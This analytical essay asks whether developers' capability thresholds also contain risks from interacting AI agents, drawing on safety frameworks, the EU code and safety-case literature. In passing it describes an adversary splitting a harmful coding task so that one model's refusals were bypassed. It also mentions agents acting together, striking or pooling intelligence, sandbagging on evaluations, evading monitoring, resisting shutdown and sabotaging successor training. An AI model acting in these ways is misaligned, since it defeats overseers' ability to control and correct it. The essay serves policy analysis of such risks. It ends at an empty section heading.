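# Do capability thresholds for single AI models also limit the risks of interacting AI agents?

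## The reply and the three premises it rests on

An AI agent is an AI model that uses tools to pursue an assigned goal over many steps, without a human directing each one. Unlike a chatbot that answers a question about flights, a travel assistant that compares flights, picks one and pays for it is an agent. Since late 2023, developers of the most capable models have published safety frameworks, policies that list the dangerous abilities a developer tests for and what it does if it finds them. Anthropic and OpenAI came first, and more than a dozen firms had followed by June 2025, according to *Risk Taxonomy and Thresholds for Frontier AI Frameworks* (2025), a report from the Frontier Model Forum, an association to which both companies belong.

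Safety frameworks rely on capability thresholds, which are levels of ability in a single model at which the framework requires added safeguards. Most frameworks cover at least two of three areas: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; cyberattacks; and autonomous behaviour that humans might fail to control. If tests show that a model has reached the threshold in one of these areas, the developer must add protections and judge whether they suffice before releasing the model or training it further. *Towards Frontier Safety Policies 'Plus'* (Pistillo, 2025) describes this as using levels of capability as a proxy for risk. Abilities of a single model that some larger harm would draw on, such as skill at breaking into computers, persuasion and autonomy, might be called component abilities.

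The frameworks address very large-scale harm. OpenAI's 2025 framework defines severe harm as thousands of people dead or gravely injured, or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), which grades such policies, gives this definition only partial credit because OpenAI does not explicitly link the figures to its capability thresholds. The argument examined here depends on that link, since it assumes that the thresholds sit at about the level of ability where severe harm becomes possible.

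### The objection: safe alone, unsafe together

Thresholds apply to one model at a time. An interaction risk is the risk of harm that arises from agents affecting one another and that doesn't show up when a developer tests each agent alone. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond, Chan and colleagues, 2025) gives the fullest account of these risks. It excludes any danger that could arise in essentially the same way with a single system, and sorts the rest by the agents' goals and whether anyone wants the agents to cooperate.

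Miscoordination occurs when agents share a goal but fail to fit their actions together. To demonstrate it, the report's contributors trained one copy of GPT-3.5 on American driving rules, under which cars pull over to the right for an ambulance, and another on Indian rules, under which they pull over to the left. Together, the two failed to clear a path in 31 of 40 simulated scenes, while models without this training failed in 2 of 40. Each specialised model had learned a good convention, so testing either one under the rules it was trained on would have revealed no problem.

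In conflict, agents with different goals end up with an outcome that could be improved for some of them without making the others worse off. Hammond and colleagues cite a benchmark in which 15 language models managed shared resources such as a fishing lake, and even the most advanced kept the resource from collapse only 54% of the time. In collusion, agents cooperate where they ought to compete. German petrol stations began to adopt adaptive pricing software widely in 2017, and in local markets with only two stations, margins rose by 28%.

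These cases fall far short of severe harm, and pricing software is hardly an AI agent in the modern sense. But they do show that a group can do damage even when no member has an ability that anyone would think to test for. Whether this mechanism scales is uncertain. Hammond and colleagues call the prospect of new goals and capabilities emerging from large groups of advanced agents somewhat speculative. In early 2025, well before OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face in July 2026, they knew of no example of advanced agents forming a collective agent of that kind.

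They also argue that miscoordination should tend to shrink as models get better at communicating and at reasoning about each other, whereas conflict and collusion may get worse. So for miscoordination, one of the three failure types, less able agents are more dangerous, and a threshold that triggers at high ability would miss them.

### The reply as an argument

The reply can grant all of this and deny that it matters much for severe harm. It holds that capability thresholds indirectly limit interaction risks, because a catastrophe among agents still needs dangerous component abilities. Spelled out, it has three premises:

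- The necessity premise: no interaction catastrophe happens without a dangerous component ability in at least one of the models involved.
- The measurement premise: tests of single models detect that ability before it matters.
- The safeguard premise: the safeguards that a threshold triggers also work when agents interact.

The conclusion follows by contradiction. Suppose a group of agents causes severe harm. By the necessity premise, at least one of them runs on a model with a dangerous component ability. By the measurement premise, the developer had found every such ability in time, so every model that had one was over a threshold and under safeguards. By the safeguard premise, those safeguards held even when the agents interacted, so the abilities could not contribute to the harm. But the harm could not have occurred without those abilities, which contradicts the supposition.

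The argument does assume that every developer whose models matter has a framework and follows it. Pistillo noted in 2025 that some developers had made no commitments, and the Frontier Model Forum reported that several frameworks let a developer reconsider its safeguards if a rival releases a comparable model without them. That weakness affects thresholds in general, though, and would be just as serious if agents never interacted.

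The meaning of the necessity premise depends on what counts as a "dangerous" ability. Every harm that agents do requires some ability; an agent that disrupts a market must at least be able to place an order. If placing orders counts as dangerous, the premise is true but useless, because no developer will set a threshold there. For the argument to work, a dangerous ability must be one that reaches a capability threshold, and a single model must have it, not just the group as a whole. An agent is "weak" here if none of its measured abilities reaches a capability threshold. The necessity premise then means that weak agents cannot together cause severe harm, however many there are and however people connect them.

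This is more plausible than it may sound. To kill thousands of people or do hundreds of billions in damage, an attacker normally has to get past people and systems whose job is to prevent it. If a thousand agents can't each find a flaw in a piece of software, it isn't obvious that they could find one by discussing it. Many of the scenarios critics describe also require abilities that developers already test for. For example, agents that all break out of their servers at the same moment need to be skilled at breaking out of servers. *Risk Analysis Techniques for Governed LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems* (2025) emphasises that a group inherits the failings of its members before it adds any of its own. Whatever makes a single model safer should therefore carry over to the group to some extent.

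One premise can fail while another holds, however, as in an experiment by Jones and others that Hammond and colleagues describe. An adversary used two models to generate code with security holes. Claude 3 Opus was capable but refused harmful requests, while Llama 2 70B was less capable and the adversary had disabled its refusals. Each model alone succeeded less than 3% of the time. The pair succeeded 43% of the time when the adversary split the job into pieces, giving the difficult but innocent-looking ones to Claude 3 Opus and the plainly harmful ones to Llama 2 70B. The necessity premise holds up fairly well here, since anyone could have measured the skill in the stronger model. The safeguard premise failed because a model that refuses harmful requests offers little protection against someone who never sends it one. The task was modest and a human coordinated the models, so the result shows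 that the safeguard premise can fail but is little evidence of how often it would fail when the stakes are severe.

### A strong reading and a weak one

On the strong reading of the reply, no severe harm occurs unless some model crosses a threshold. A single case of severe harm from interacting agents that were all weak would refute this. The ambulance and petrol station cases don't qualify, because the harm in them is too small by many orders of magnitude.

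On the weak reading, thresholds remove most of the risk. One counterexample barely touches this claim. It turns on how the risk is shared out, and a crude model helps to see what it requires. Take the total interaction risk, measured as expected harm. Let *a* be the share of it that runs through a model with a dangerous component ability, *d* the share of that part which tests detect in time, and *s* the share of the detected part which the safeguards prevent. Then the thresholds remove

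*a* × *d* × *s*

of the total. Suppose, with numbers invented for the purpose, that 80% of the risk runs through a dangerous ability, that tests catch 90% of that, and that safeguards stop 70% of what the tests catch. The product is about 0.5, so thresholds remove half the risk, which is a lot but is not "most". If the three shares are equal, each has to be above 0.79 before the product passes one half. The weak reading therefore asks for rather more than a plausible necessity premise. It needs all three premises to hold fairly well at once.

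However, the shares measure expected harm rather than the number of incidents, so a hundred market glitches might count for less than one engineered pandemic. If the worst outcomes are the ones that most need expert-level ability, *a* could be close to 1 even if weak agents cause incidents every week.

### Who makes the reply

Goemans, Altman and colleagues (2026), of Google DeepMind and the Centre for the Governance of AI, give the clearest statement of something close to this reply, although they disagree with it. In *Position*, they argue that governance centred on the model becomes less effective as more ability comes from what people add to a model after its developer has trained it. They mean extra computing time for each task, software and tools wrapped around the model (often called scaffolding), and restricted assets such as classified data. They raise the objection that the base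 model's abilities still limit what these additions can achieve, and they concede that there is evidence for it. Many of the well-known successes of scaffolding used models at or near the frontier, including Big Sleep, the Google system that was the first language-model agent to discover a previously unknown software vulnerability.

They answer that even if the best models still set the upper limit of ability, the level of ability that is widely accessible keeps rising, and so does the number of people who can bring about something dangerous. They want other forms of governance to complement thresholds rather than replace them. This answer mostly concerns the measurement premise, since a model can score below a threshold when its developer tests it, then behave like one above it once someone else has built the right software around it. The answer leaves the necessity premise largely intact,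 because a dangerous ability is still involved.

Goemans and colleagues direct their objection at the structure around a model, which need not involve several agents, so it is closely related to the reply but not identical to it. They are less accommodating about interacting agents, writing that wide deployment can produce a "collective capability" that nobody could predict at the level of the model. Following Hammond's group, they also hold that evaluators can't assess miscoordination, conflict or collusion by testing a model in isolation. Yet they accept that safety frameworks are robust "to an extent" as models become more agentic, and that governing the model would remain useful against certain dangerous capabilities. That concession could support a cautious form of the weak reading.

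Otherwise, the reply is mostly implicit in how developers build their frameworks. Meta, as quoted by the Frontier Model Forum, defines the capabilities it looks for as those "essential to enabling the realization of a threat scenario". This is a narrow form of the necessity premise. It concerns what a given model contributes to a given scenario, so it does not show that Meta holds a view about populations of agents. The Frontier Model Forum acknowledges a related gap, which it calls risk creep. Many models may each add a risk too small to cross a threshold, and these risks may compound.

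### The inability argument

Safety engineers have a more developed version of the idea that weak systems are safe, called the inability argument. It is used in safety cases, which are structured arguments, backed by evidence, that a system is safe for a particular use in a particular setting. The practice of writing them began formally in the British nuclear industry in 1965, according to *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026). *Safety Cases* (Clymer, Gabrieli and colleagues, 2024) applies the practice to AI catastrophes and explains the possible arguments with the example of a robber and a diamond. One might be confident that the robber won't steal the diamond because he is in jail (control), because he doesn't steal (trustworthiness), because the head of the security firm vouches for the diamond's safety (deference), or because the robber is an infant (inability).

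Testers first list the ways an AI system, or people using it, could cause an unacceptable outcome if nothing restrained them. For each one, they devise a proxy task, a harmless task chosen so that a system that fails it couldn't do the real thing. To test whether a system could survive and earn money on the internet by itself, for instance, they might check whether it can set up an account on Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small paid jobs. They then train the system specifically to succeed at the proxy tasks, in case it is hiding an ability or needs training to show it. If it still fails, and the testers have been about as inventive as real attackers would be, they may conclude that the system is too weak to be dangerous. Ideally it fails by a wide margin, because someone may later find better scaffolding for it.

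Clymer and colleagues rate this as potentially very strong evidence, and practical to obtain, but they expect it to stop being available as systems become more capable, because a system able to automate half of all cognitive work would probably have some of the abilities on the list. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) states the same expectation and explicitly connects this kind of argument to safety frameworks, since a developer can argue that a system is safe because it crosses none of a set of capability thresholds. Goemans, Buhl and colleagues observed in *Safety case template for frontier AI* (2024) that developers were largely relying on inability arguments, explicitly or not.

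The reply extends the inability argument from one system to any number of them. If each of *n* systems has an independent probability *p* of causing a catastrophe on its own, the probability that at least one of them does so is 1 − (1 − *p*)<sup>*n*</sup>. When inability is total, *p* is zero and the number of systems makes no difference, which makes the extension appealing. But if *p* is even one in a million, a million systems give a probability of about 63%. Clymer and colleagues present this formula as naive, partly because developers who noticed one failed attempt would tighten their controls before the next. A more basic limitation here is that the formula covers only systems that act alone and leaves out their effects on one another.

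Clymer and colleagues therefore make interaction a separate step of the safety case. After arguing that each small group of AI systems, people and software is safe on its own, developers must also estimate the chance that the groups together cause an unacceptable outcome. Three strategies seem easier for many systems than for one. The systems could misbehave all at once, before anyone has time to react. They could go on strike in places that depend on them, such as hospitals or electric grids. Or a large number of them could pool their intelligence to develop a biological weapon that none of them could develop alone.

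If pooled intelligence works, it contradicts the necessity premise, because the group would have a dangerous ability that no model in it has. Clymer and colleagues offer it as a possibility, by analogy with what large numbers of people achieve together, and have no experimental evidence for it. They suggest testing it by measuring the quality of the research that AI systems produce as their number rises from 10 to 100 to 1,000. They warn that the systems might deliberately underperform in such a test, and that standard capability evaluations may become impractical with thousands of systems.

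The 2024 template involves a related assumption. It covers cyberattack, so assessing a system's overall safety requires adding up the separate kinds of risk. In a footnote, Goemans and colleagues presume that risks which are acceptable one by one remain acceptable in aggregate, and in the template they list this as a claim that would need separate support, probably from outside assessors. The reply has to add up risks across systems rather than across kinds of risk within one system, which seems harder to support because each system can change what the others do.

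### Ability and authority

Unlike the other two strategies, a strike doesn't require clever agents. Agents in a hospital can strike effectively if the hospital needs the work they do there.

They have authority, meaning what an agent is permitted and connected to do, such as trade, pay or issue orders. This is different from how able the agent is. A house-sitter with the keys can ruin a house by leaving a tap running, while a master locksmith on another continent can do nothing to it, so we would learn little about the risk to the house by testing their skill with locks.

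Capability thresholds test what a model is able to do. A bank, an army or a shop decides how much authority an agent gets, usually long after the developer has finished testing the model. Goemans and colleagues therefore propose a separate "agent governance" that covers what people delegate and how agents may interact. If an agent can cause severe harm through the authority it is given, without the ability that the thresholds test for, then the necessity premise is false, and better tests of ability won't make it true.

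A defender of the reply can answer in two ways. The first is that few people hold authority over anything that could kill thousands, and those who do have strong reasons not to hand it to a weak agent. This answer depends on people being cautious in practice, which is an empirical question. By early 2025, according to Hammond and colleagues, groups of advanced agents were still relatively rare but were already trading million-dollar assets and recommending actions to commanders in battle. The second answer is that badly designed ordinary software can already do damage if someone connects it to the wrong system, and safety frameworks are meant for risks that a new model adds beyond those of existing tools. That is a reason to leave such harms to other rules, but it doesn't show that capability thresholds limit them.

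*Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats* (2026) criticises developers for often not saying whether they assess a model's raw capability or that capability combined with its surroundings, such as the user's skill. A developer whose threshold measured the combination would have to state how much authority it assumed the model had, and the same model might then fall below the threshold on a travel site and above it inside a payment system.

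## What the developers' thresholds and the EU code measure

The reply counts only abilities that reach a capability threshold as dangerous, so it depends on where developers have set their thresholds and which abilities have none. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) has been in its second version since April 2025. Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) reached version 3.1 in April 2026. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) reached version 3.4 in July 2026, after four versions earlier that year.

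According to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face*, OpenAI announced on 18 August 2026 that it was rewriting its framework because its models were approaching or reaching the highest thresholds in it. It isn't clear whether the new version has come out or whether it will cover groups of agents. On the same day, OpenAI also announced stronger monitoring during development, earlier safeguards, and more computing power for research into how its systems reason and act, none of which is specific to interacting agents.

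### How a path to harm becomes a threshold

Google DeepMind describes the method most plainly. It identifies the main foreseeable ways a model could lead to severe harm, then works out the smallest set of capabilities a model would need to do so. That set becomes a threshold, called a critical capability level. For some dangers, the company adds a lower "tracked" level for harm that is significant but not severe. If tests show that a model has reached neither kind of level, Google DeepMind accepts the risk of releasing it, reasoning that the model "should not possess the capabilities required to substantially contribute" to such harm.

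This is the best support for the reply. A threshold derived in this way is meant to mark the level of capability below which a model can't cause a particular catastrophe. If the analysts have set that level correctly, something like the necessity premise holds by construction for every path they considered, at least when one model acts alone.

For biological weapons, for example, OpenAI divides the process of making one into five stages: ideation, acquisition, magnification, formulation and release. Experts write test questions for each stage, such as how to fix a laboratory process that has gone wrong. Testers also check whether the model can use relevant tools directly, for instance to order materials online. A model reaches High, the lower of OpenAI's two thresholds, if it gives people with only a basic technical background meaningful help in creating a known threat, beyond what the tools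 of 2021 offered.

Anthropic bases its threshold for novel biological and chemical weapons on what it sees as the main barrier to attackers now, the scarce expertise of perhaps a few hundred leading specialists. A model reaches the threshold when a well-funded team could use it instead of recruiting one of them. If no model can replace such a specialist, it is hard to see why running more copies would help, so the threshold seems to limit this risk from interacting agents too.

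The method can miss abilities that are spread across a group of models. Suppose a path to harm requires three abilities, *x*, *y* and *z*, and a model crosses the threshold when it has all of them. If model A has only *x* and *y*, and model B has only *y* and *z*, neither crosses the threshold, but a group containing both has all three abilities. Google DeepMind derives the smallest set of abilities that a single model would need, but the reply depends on the smallest set that a group would need.

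The thresholds still seem defensible for paths to harm that analysts have foreseen. Model A already contributes substantially to the harm, so a careful developer would arguably place it above the threshold. Such neat divisions of skill are also probably uncommon, because general-purpose models tend to improve at many things together. These points don't help with an unforeseen path that runs through the behaviour of many agents, because the derivation starts from foreseeable paths.

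OpenAI also has explicit criteria for whether an ability gets a threshold in the first place. It tracks an ability only if the resulting risk meets five conditions:

- Someone can identify a plausible causal path from the ability to severe harm.
- Tests can measure abilities that closely track the potential for that harm.
- The harm would be severe.
- The outcome is new, in that nobody could achieve it at the same scale or cost with the tools of 2021.
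- The harm would be immediate, or impossible to remedy once it had begun.

OpenAI keeps a separate list of research categories, which are abilities that don't meet all of these criteria but could still "cause or contribute to severe harm". It studies them without setting thresholds. So the absence of a threshold doesn't mean that OpenAI considers an ability harmless, and the reply can't rest on that assumption.

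Several of the conditions would be hard for an interaction risk to meet. A danger that appears only when thousands of agents interact is difficult to measure in advance. Damage that builds up slowly and can be repaired fails the last condition, and damage that ordinary software could have done in 2021 fails the fourth. The conditions would exclude such risks no matter how likely they were.

Still, the frameworks cover some of what is built around a model. OpenAI applies its framework to any agentic system that substantially advances the frontier of capability, including systems that only its own staff use. Its testers use the best available scaffolding and versions of the model that almost never refuse, and OpenAI regards the result as a lower bound on what the model could do. Google DeepMind likewise tries to assess the systems that people are likely to build with a model. A team of agents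 that one developer sells as a product could therefore be subject to a threshold. But no developer can test the group that forms when customers of several companies connect their agents together.

### How much harm counts as severe

OpenAI defines severe harm as thousands of people dead or gravely injured, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. It set this bar high on purpose, so that the largest risks get attention in proportion to their size. Its other safety work covers smaller harms. Anthropic defines catastrophic risk without figures, as the most severe potential harms, such as existential threats or the "fundamental destabilization of global systems".

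OpenAI also sets a much lower bar in its *Frontier Governance Framework*, which it wrote to meet legal requirements. This framework covers risks that a model will materially contribute to more than 50 deaths, or to $1 billion in property damage or losses, from a single incident. When it published the document in May 2026, OpenAI (2026) said that the *Preparedness Framework* remained the foundation of its approach to the most serious risks.

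The strength of the reply depends a good deal on which bar is used. A $5 billion loss caused by interacting agents would be five times the legal bar but still far short of severe harm. The reply could still hold as a claim about catastrophe, but it would be less reassuring to a regulator who wanted to prevent the loss. The phrase "single incident" also matters, because agents that each cause modest damage in many places might never produce one incident large enough to count.

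### Cyber offence, the best-covered ability

Developers cover the three component abilities that matter most for agents very unevenly.

| Ability | OpenAI (April 2025) | Anthropic (July 2026) | Google DeepMind (April 2026) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cyber offence | Two thresholds, High and Critical | Apparently none | Critical capability level |
| Autonomy | Research categories without thresholds, but two thresholds for AI self-improvement | One threshold that combines moderate autonomy with reliance and access, and one for automated research | Tracked level for stealth and situational awareness, and critical levels for AI research |
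| Persuasion | None since April 2025 | Apparently none | Exploratory critical capability level |

A model reaches OpenAI's High threshold for cyber offence if it removes the bottlenecks that now limit the scale of cyberattacks, either by automating whole operations against reasonably well-defended targets or by automating the discovery and exploitation of useful vulnerabilities. OpenAI requires protections against misuse before it releases such a model to customers, and protections against the model acting contrary to its developers' intentions before the company uses it internally on a large scale.

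The Critical threshold requires much more skill. A model reaches it if, using tools but without human help, it can find and exploit previously unknown flaws of every severity in many well-defended critical systems. It also reaches it if it can plan and carry out a new kind of attack on hardened targets, given only a broad goal. Under the framework, OpenAI must then halt further development until it has specified adequate safeguards.

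This rule became relevant in August 2026, when OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it couldn't rule out Critical ability in Astra, a model it had not yet released. Axios reported later that month that OpenAI had paused one kind of training for two weeks. Its largest planned training run was also on hold, as were many research tasks that involved Astra or cyber ability. This was not a complete halt, but OpenAI had not found that Astra had reached the threshold. The threshold still led OpenAI to pause substantial work before the model's release, as the reply would predict.

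Google DeepMind also has a critical level for models that help with cyberattacks. When a model reaches it, the company must reduce the remaining risk of harm to an acceptable level before releasing the model outside the company, using measures such as safety training and monitoring. The company does not require these measures for internal use or further development, which leaves a gap if many agents are working together internally.

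Anthropic's table of thresholds seems to omit cyber offence. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), a comparison by the AI evaluation organisation METR, listed cyber operations among the threats that an older version of Anthropic's policy covered. Anthropic points out that the policy is only one part of its safety work, so it may well handle the danger elsewhere. But without a threshold for cyber offence, a test result can't be relied on to trigger safeguards.

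### Autonomy, alone and in combination

OpenAI used to track "model autonomy" as a single ability. In 2025 it split this into AI self-improvement, which has thresholds, and two research categories, which don't. The first research category, long-range autonomy, is a model's ability to carry out something like a major cyberattack through a long series of actions without human direction. The second, autonomous replication and adaptation, is a model's ability to survive, copy itself, resist shutdown, gather resources and commit crimes that together amount to severe harm. OpenAI said it had not yet worked out how these abilities would lead to harm well enough to track them fully.

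OpenAI attaches consequences to long-range autonomy only if the model has also reached High or Critical in a tracked category. It then requires a report on safeguards against the model acting on aims of its own. An autonomous model that is below High in hacking, biology and AI research triggers no requirement through this route.

The definition of autonomous replication fits the reply less well, because it specifies severe harm caused without any ability that OpenAI tracks. OpenAI thus considers it conceivable that a catastrophe could occur without crossing any of its current thresholds. It plans to respond by making the category a tracked one. Whether a threshold would then exist in time depends on noticing the ability early, so the reply depends on the measurement premise.

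OpenAI's legal document goes further. It sorts the risk of losing control of a model into three tiers:

- At tier 1, a model reliably completes complex tasks of many steps but falls short of human experts.
- At tier 2, it works at about the level of an expert and can reliably escape detection, even when people monitor the reasoning it writes out before acting.
- At tier 3, it surpasses the best experts on most complex projects, works alone for long periods, and is so stealthy that monitoring can't rule out its evading human control.

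OpenAI calls these tiers exploratory, except for the parts on self-improvement. They cover autonomy and deception more directly than the *Preparedness Framework*, but they describe what a single model can do.

Anthropic uses a different sort of threshold, which considers a system's authority as well as its ability. Under the column heading "capability or usage threshold", one entry covers AI systems that people rely on heavily and that have "extensive access to sensitive assets". These systems need only "moderate capacity" for autonomous action and subterfuge. They reach the threshold if they could plausibly carry out sabotage that would irreversibly and substantially raise the odds of a later global catastrophe.

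This is the best answer in the three frameworks to the worry that an agent of limited skill might do great damage from a powerful position. A model that was harmless in the laboratory could reach the threshold once a company gave it enough access. In the near term, Anthropic expects the threshold to matter mostly inside major AI companies, where a system could interfere with the training of its successors. Later it might apply in governments and other high-stakes settings. Applying the threshold requires knowing how much access the agents have. Anthropic can find this out within its own company, but it knows far less about how a customer's agents interact with other firms' agents.

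The threshold also triggers fairly mild measures. Anthropic commits to describing its systems' abilities and tendencies, its monitoring and the overall risk in published reports. It recommends that the whole industry require a strong argument that no such sabotage will occur, and it allows that argument to rely heavily on limits to capability at first. The inability argument could therefore be used even for systems that already have a lot of authority.

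GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* notes that the first version of Anthropic's policy committed the company to pause if it couldn't put adequate protections in place before reaching the next level. Since February 2026, Anthropic has separated its own plans from its recommendations for the industry, which it says it can't promise to follow alone. It argues that when careful developers stop and others don't, the least careful set the pace of development. Anthropic may be right, but the change weakens the safeguard premise, because reaching a threshold no longer guarantees that the recommended protections will follow.

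Google DeepMind has no critical level for autonomy itself, though it considers agency and tool use when it assesses other risks. Its nearest equivalent is a tracked level for stealth and situational awareness, roughly a model's ability to hide what it is doing and understand its own circumstances. The company can accept a model at this level if the safeguards are good enough, or if the model is very unlikely to have the tendencies that would make it dangerous. *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, in the newsletter frontierrisk, welcomed the tracked levels but found that the framework still relied on internal judgement with limited outside accountability.

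In one area, automated AI research, developers do measure what many AI systems achieve together. Anthropic's threshold is met if its models could replace all its research scientists and engineers at competitive cost, or if AI progress doubles in speed and automation is a plausible cause of much of the increase. Doubling is a demanding standard because progress multiplies. If a normal year brought a ninefold gain in effective computing scale, a year at double speed would bring an 81-fold gain. OpenAI's Critical threshold for self-improvement can also be met through faster progress, if a model makes it possible to develop a new generation of models in a fifth of the time this took in 2024 and keeps up that pace for several months.

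These tests apply equally whether one copy of a model did the work or a hundred thousand did. They show that a threshold on collective results is possible, at least where a single company runs all the agents and can observe its own output. Agents in a financial market have many owners, and no developer sees everything they produce. A threshold on their collective results would need someone who could observe the whole market, such as a regulator or an exchange.

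### Persuasion, dropped by one developer and added by another

The first version of OpenAI's framework had a Critical threshold for content persuasive enough to convince almost anyone to take action. In April 2025 OpenAI removed persuasion from the framework and did not keep it even as a research category. It said that these risks don't fit its definition of severe harm and that many of them need solutions "at a systemic or societal level". It now relies on rules against using its products for political campaigning and lobbying, and on investigations into influence operations.

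The blogger thezvi, in *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, found this argument unconvincing. He agreed that persuasion calls for a response from society, but not that this relieves OpenAI of responsibility. He also asked o3, an OpenAI model, and its answer described the company's argument as coherent but strategically weak and recommended restoring persuasion as at least a research category. A model's answer is not strong evidence about policy, but thezvi's objection seems right, because a danger can require both a careful developer and a prepared public.

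OpenAI's reasoning weakens the reply more than the removal itself does. OpenAI holds that the harm from persuasion depends largely on how people use models across a society, so model-level measures are the wrong tool. It repeats the point in its legal document, arguing that monitoring after release may address manipulation better than testing before release. Critics of capability thresholds make much the same claim about interacting agents.

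Persuasion can be a component ability even if it can't cause severe harm by itself. A defender could cite that limit to explain why persuasion has no threshold, which fits OpenAI's stated reason. But OpenAI's own description of long-range autonomy includes social engineering, which means tricking people into giving away access, as something an autonomous attack may require. A model's skill at this would matter to the attack, and OpenAI has no separate threshold for it.

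Google DeepMind moved in the opposite direction in September 2025, when it added a critical level for harmful manipulation. Axios' *Google AI risk document spotlights risk of models resisting shutdown* (2025) quotes the definition as covering models that people could misuse to "systematically and substantially change beliefs and behaviors" in high-stakes settings. The 2026 version describes the risk as misuse that could reasonably result in large-scale harm. Because the threshold concerns misuse, it leads to the same kind of safeguards before release as the one for cyber offence.

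Google DeepMind (2026) has also tried to measure this ability directly. It recorded participants' attitudes, then randomly assigned them to use no AI, a model explicitly instructed to steer them, or a model without such instructions. Researchers measured changes in participants' attitudes and behaviour to assess how well the model manipulated them, and also examined how readily it tried. Google DeepMind still calls the threshold exploratory, and its method tests the effect of AI on people. A model might be poor at changing human minds but very good at talking another agent into a bad payment, or the reverse.

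Few other developers have followed. Of the twelve companies whose policies METR compared in December 2025, only Google DeepMind and NVIDIA listed persuasion or manipulation by name as a threat. Anthropic's current table doesn't seem to include it either. The reply therefore fails on its own terms for persuasion with most developers. If a catastrophe among agents resulted from persuasion and no other dangerous ability, these developers' tests would trigger no safeguard, because they have no threshold for persuasion.

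### The EU code and the requirement to measure capability

The EU's AI Act places duties on companies that provide the most powerful general-purpose models, and a Code of Practice, published in 2025, sets out how companies that sign it can meet these duties. In the code's chapter on safety and security, the rule for deciding how much risk is acceptable begins with the single model, even though the chapter uses the term "systemic risk", which sounds as though it concerns whole systems of interacting parts.

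METR reproduces this rule, which is Measure 4.1 of the Code. A company must define tiers "in terms of model capabilities" for each systemic risk it identifies, and may also use the model's tendencies, risk estimates, or other suitable metrics. The tiers must be measurable, and at least one must be above what the model has reached so far.

A company that had identified a risk from interacting agents would therefore still have to define its tiers by what the model can do. The measure would also let it include the number of agents running, or how much authority they had, as other suitable metrics, but wouldn't require this. California's law on frontier AI, Senate Bill 53, similarly requires large developers to describe the thresholds they use to judge whether a model has capabilities that could pose a catastrophic risk.

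OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, which is also the public summary that the Code calls for, shows how one company applies the Code. It names four systemic risks: cyber offence; chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; harmful manipulation; and loss of control. All except manipulation have tiers, and OpenAI says its approach to manipulation is still exploratory. This appears to conflict with the rule that every identified risk must have tiers, although the summary may leave out detail that regulators see.

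Some measures in the document could detect harm among agents. Besides testing the model, OpenAI draws on market analyses, outside research and monitoring after release. It also has a procedure for investigating incidents and reporting them to the authorities where the law requires it. OpenAI would probably learn through these measures if agents from different companies began to do damage together. But the harm would already have started by then, whereas according to the reply, a test of the model will reveal the danger beforehand.

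### A limit based on how well a model predicts text

In late November 2026, OpenAI proposed a more general kind of threshold. Its chief scientist, Pachocki (2026), argued in *Perplexity and Intelligence* that developers should compare models by perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text. In *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*, Constantin (2026) reported a broader proposal by OpenAI's leaders, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, on 30 November.

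A language model reads a text as a series of tokens, which are words or parts of words, and assigns a probability to each possible next token. Let *p*<sub>1</sub>, *p*<sub>2</sub> and so on be the probabilities that it gave to the tokens that in fact came next. For a text of *N* tokens, the log-perplexity is

*L* = −(1/*N*) × (log *p*<sub>1</sub> + log *p*<sub>2</sub> + … + log *p*<sub>*N*</sub>)

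and the perplexity is *e*<sup>*L*</sup> if the logarithms are natural ones. Lower is better, and a model that predicted every token with certainty would have a log-perplexity of zero. PYMNTS's *OpenAI Pitches Perplexity Score to Set AI Safety Limits* reports that OpenAI's figure fell from about 0.99 for GPT-3.5 to below 0.8 for later models. With natural logarithms, this means that the typical probability given to the correct token rose from about 37% to more than 45%.

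Pachocki argues that most of the intelligence in modern AI comes from training a model to predict a huge body of text, and that the other techniques make use of what this training has produced. He says surprising new abilities appear mainly through better prediction, so a limit on it could hold back dangers that nobody has yet thought to test for. He wants developers to agree not to cross such a limit until they can understand and monitor AI behaviour to a set standard.

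OpenAI adopts this idea alongside other evaluations in *People must remain in control of the future*. It proposes basing the criteria for passing the first threshold on how well people can monitor a model, because monitoring has become harder as models have grown more capable. But Pachocki set neither a first limit nor a date. The Greek publication Infocom notes that OpenAI also didn't say how anyone would enforce the limits, and that outsiders can't verify OpenAI's figures, which come from its internal code.

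Mint's *What is perplexity metric* quotes Pachocki admitting four weaknesses of perplexity. Developers train and test on different data, so their scores are hard to compare. Perplexity doesn't correspond directly to any task people care about. Nobody knows the lowest perplexity a model could reach, and near that floor a small gain in prediction may mean a large gain in intelligence. The most serious weakness is that perplexity misses advances made after the initial training on text. In particular, chain-of-thought reasoning, in which a model works through a problem in writing before it answers, greatly increases what a model can do but leaves its perplexity unchanged.

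In *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, thezvi observes from OpenAI's own figures that perplexity differed little between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, although the models were almost three years apart. He concludes that nearly all of OpenAI's progress from 2023 to late 2025 came from later stages of training and from the shift to models that reason, with the larger GPT-4.5 as the exception. Chatbots turned into useful agents in the same years, and a limit based on perplexity would have registered almost none of that change.

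*At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, by Ivanov, compares downloadable reasoning models whose base models had the same perplexity. Their scores on a broad capability index still rose about half as fast as those of the best downloadable models, with a plausible range of 35% to 75%. If the leading companies' models behave the same way, a cap on perplexity could at most halve the speed of progress. Ivanov is unsure that they do, especially if a cap pushed developers to put all their effort into other methods.

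A cap on perplexity would nonetheless have an advantage over thresholds derived from particular paths to harm, because nobody would have to foresee the path. If persuasion improves as prediction improves, a cap would limit it even at a company that has no threshold for persuasion. This would support the reply in cases where an interaction catastrophe requires models more capable than those now in use. But a model's perplexity is the same whether a company runs one copy or a million, and whether those copies sort email or trade bonds. So a cap would not stop customers from connecting more of the models they already have, or from giving those models more authority.

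## OpenAI's agents and the attack on Hugging Face, July 2026

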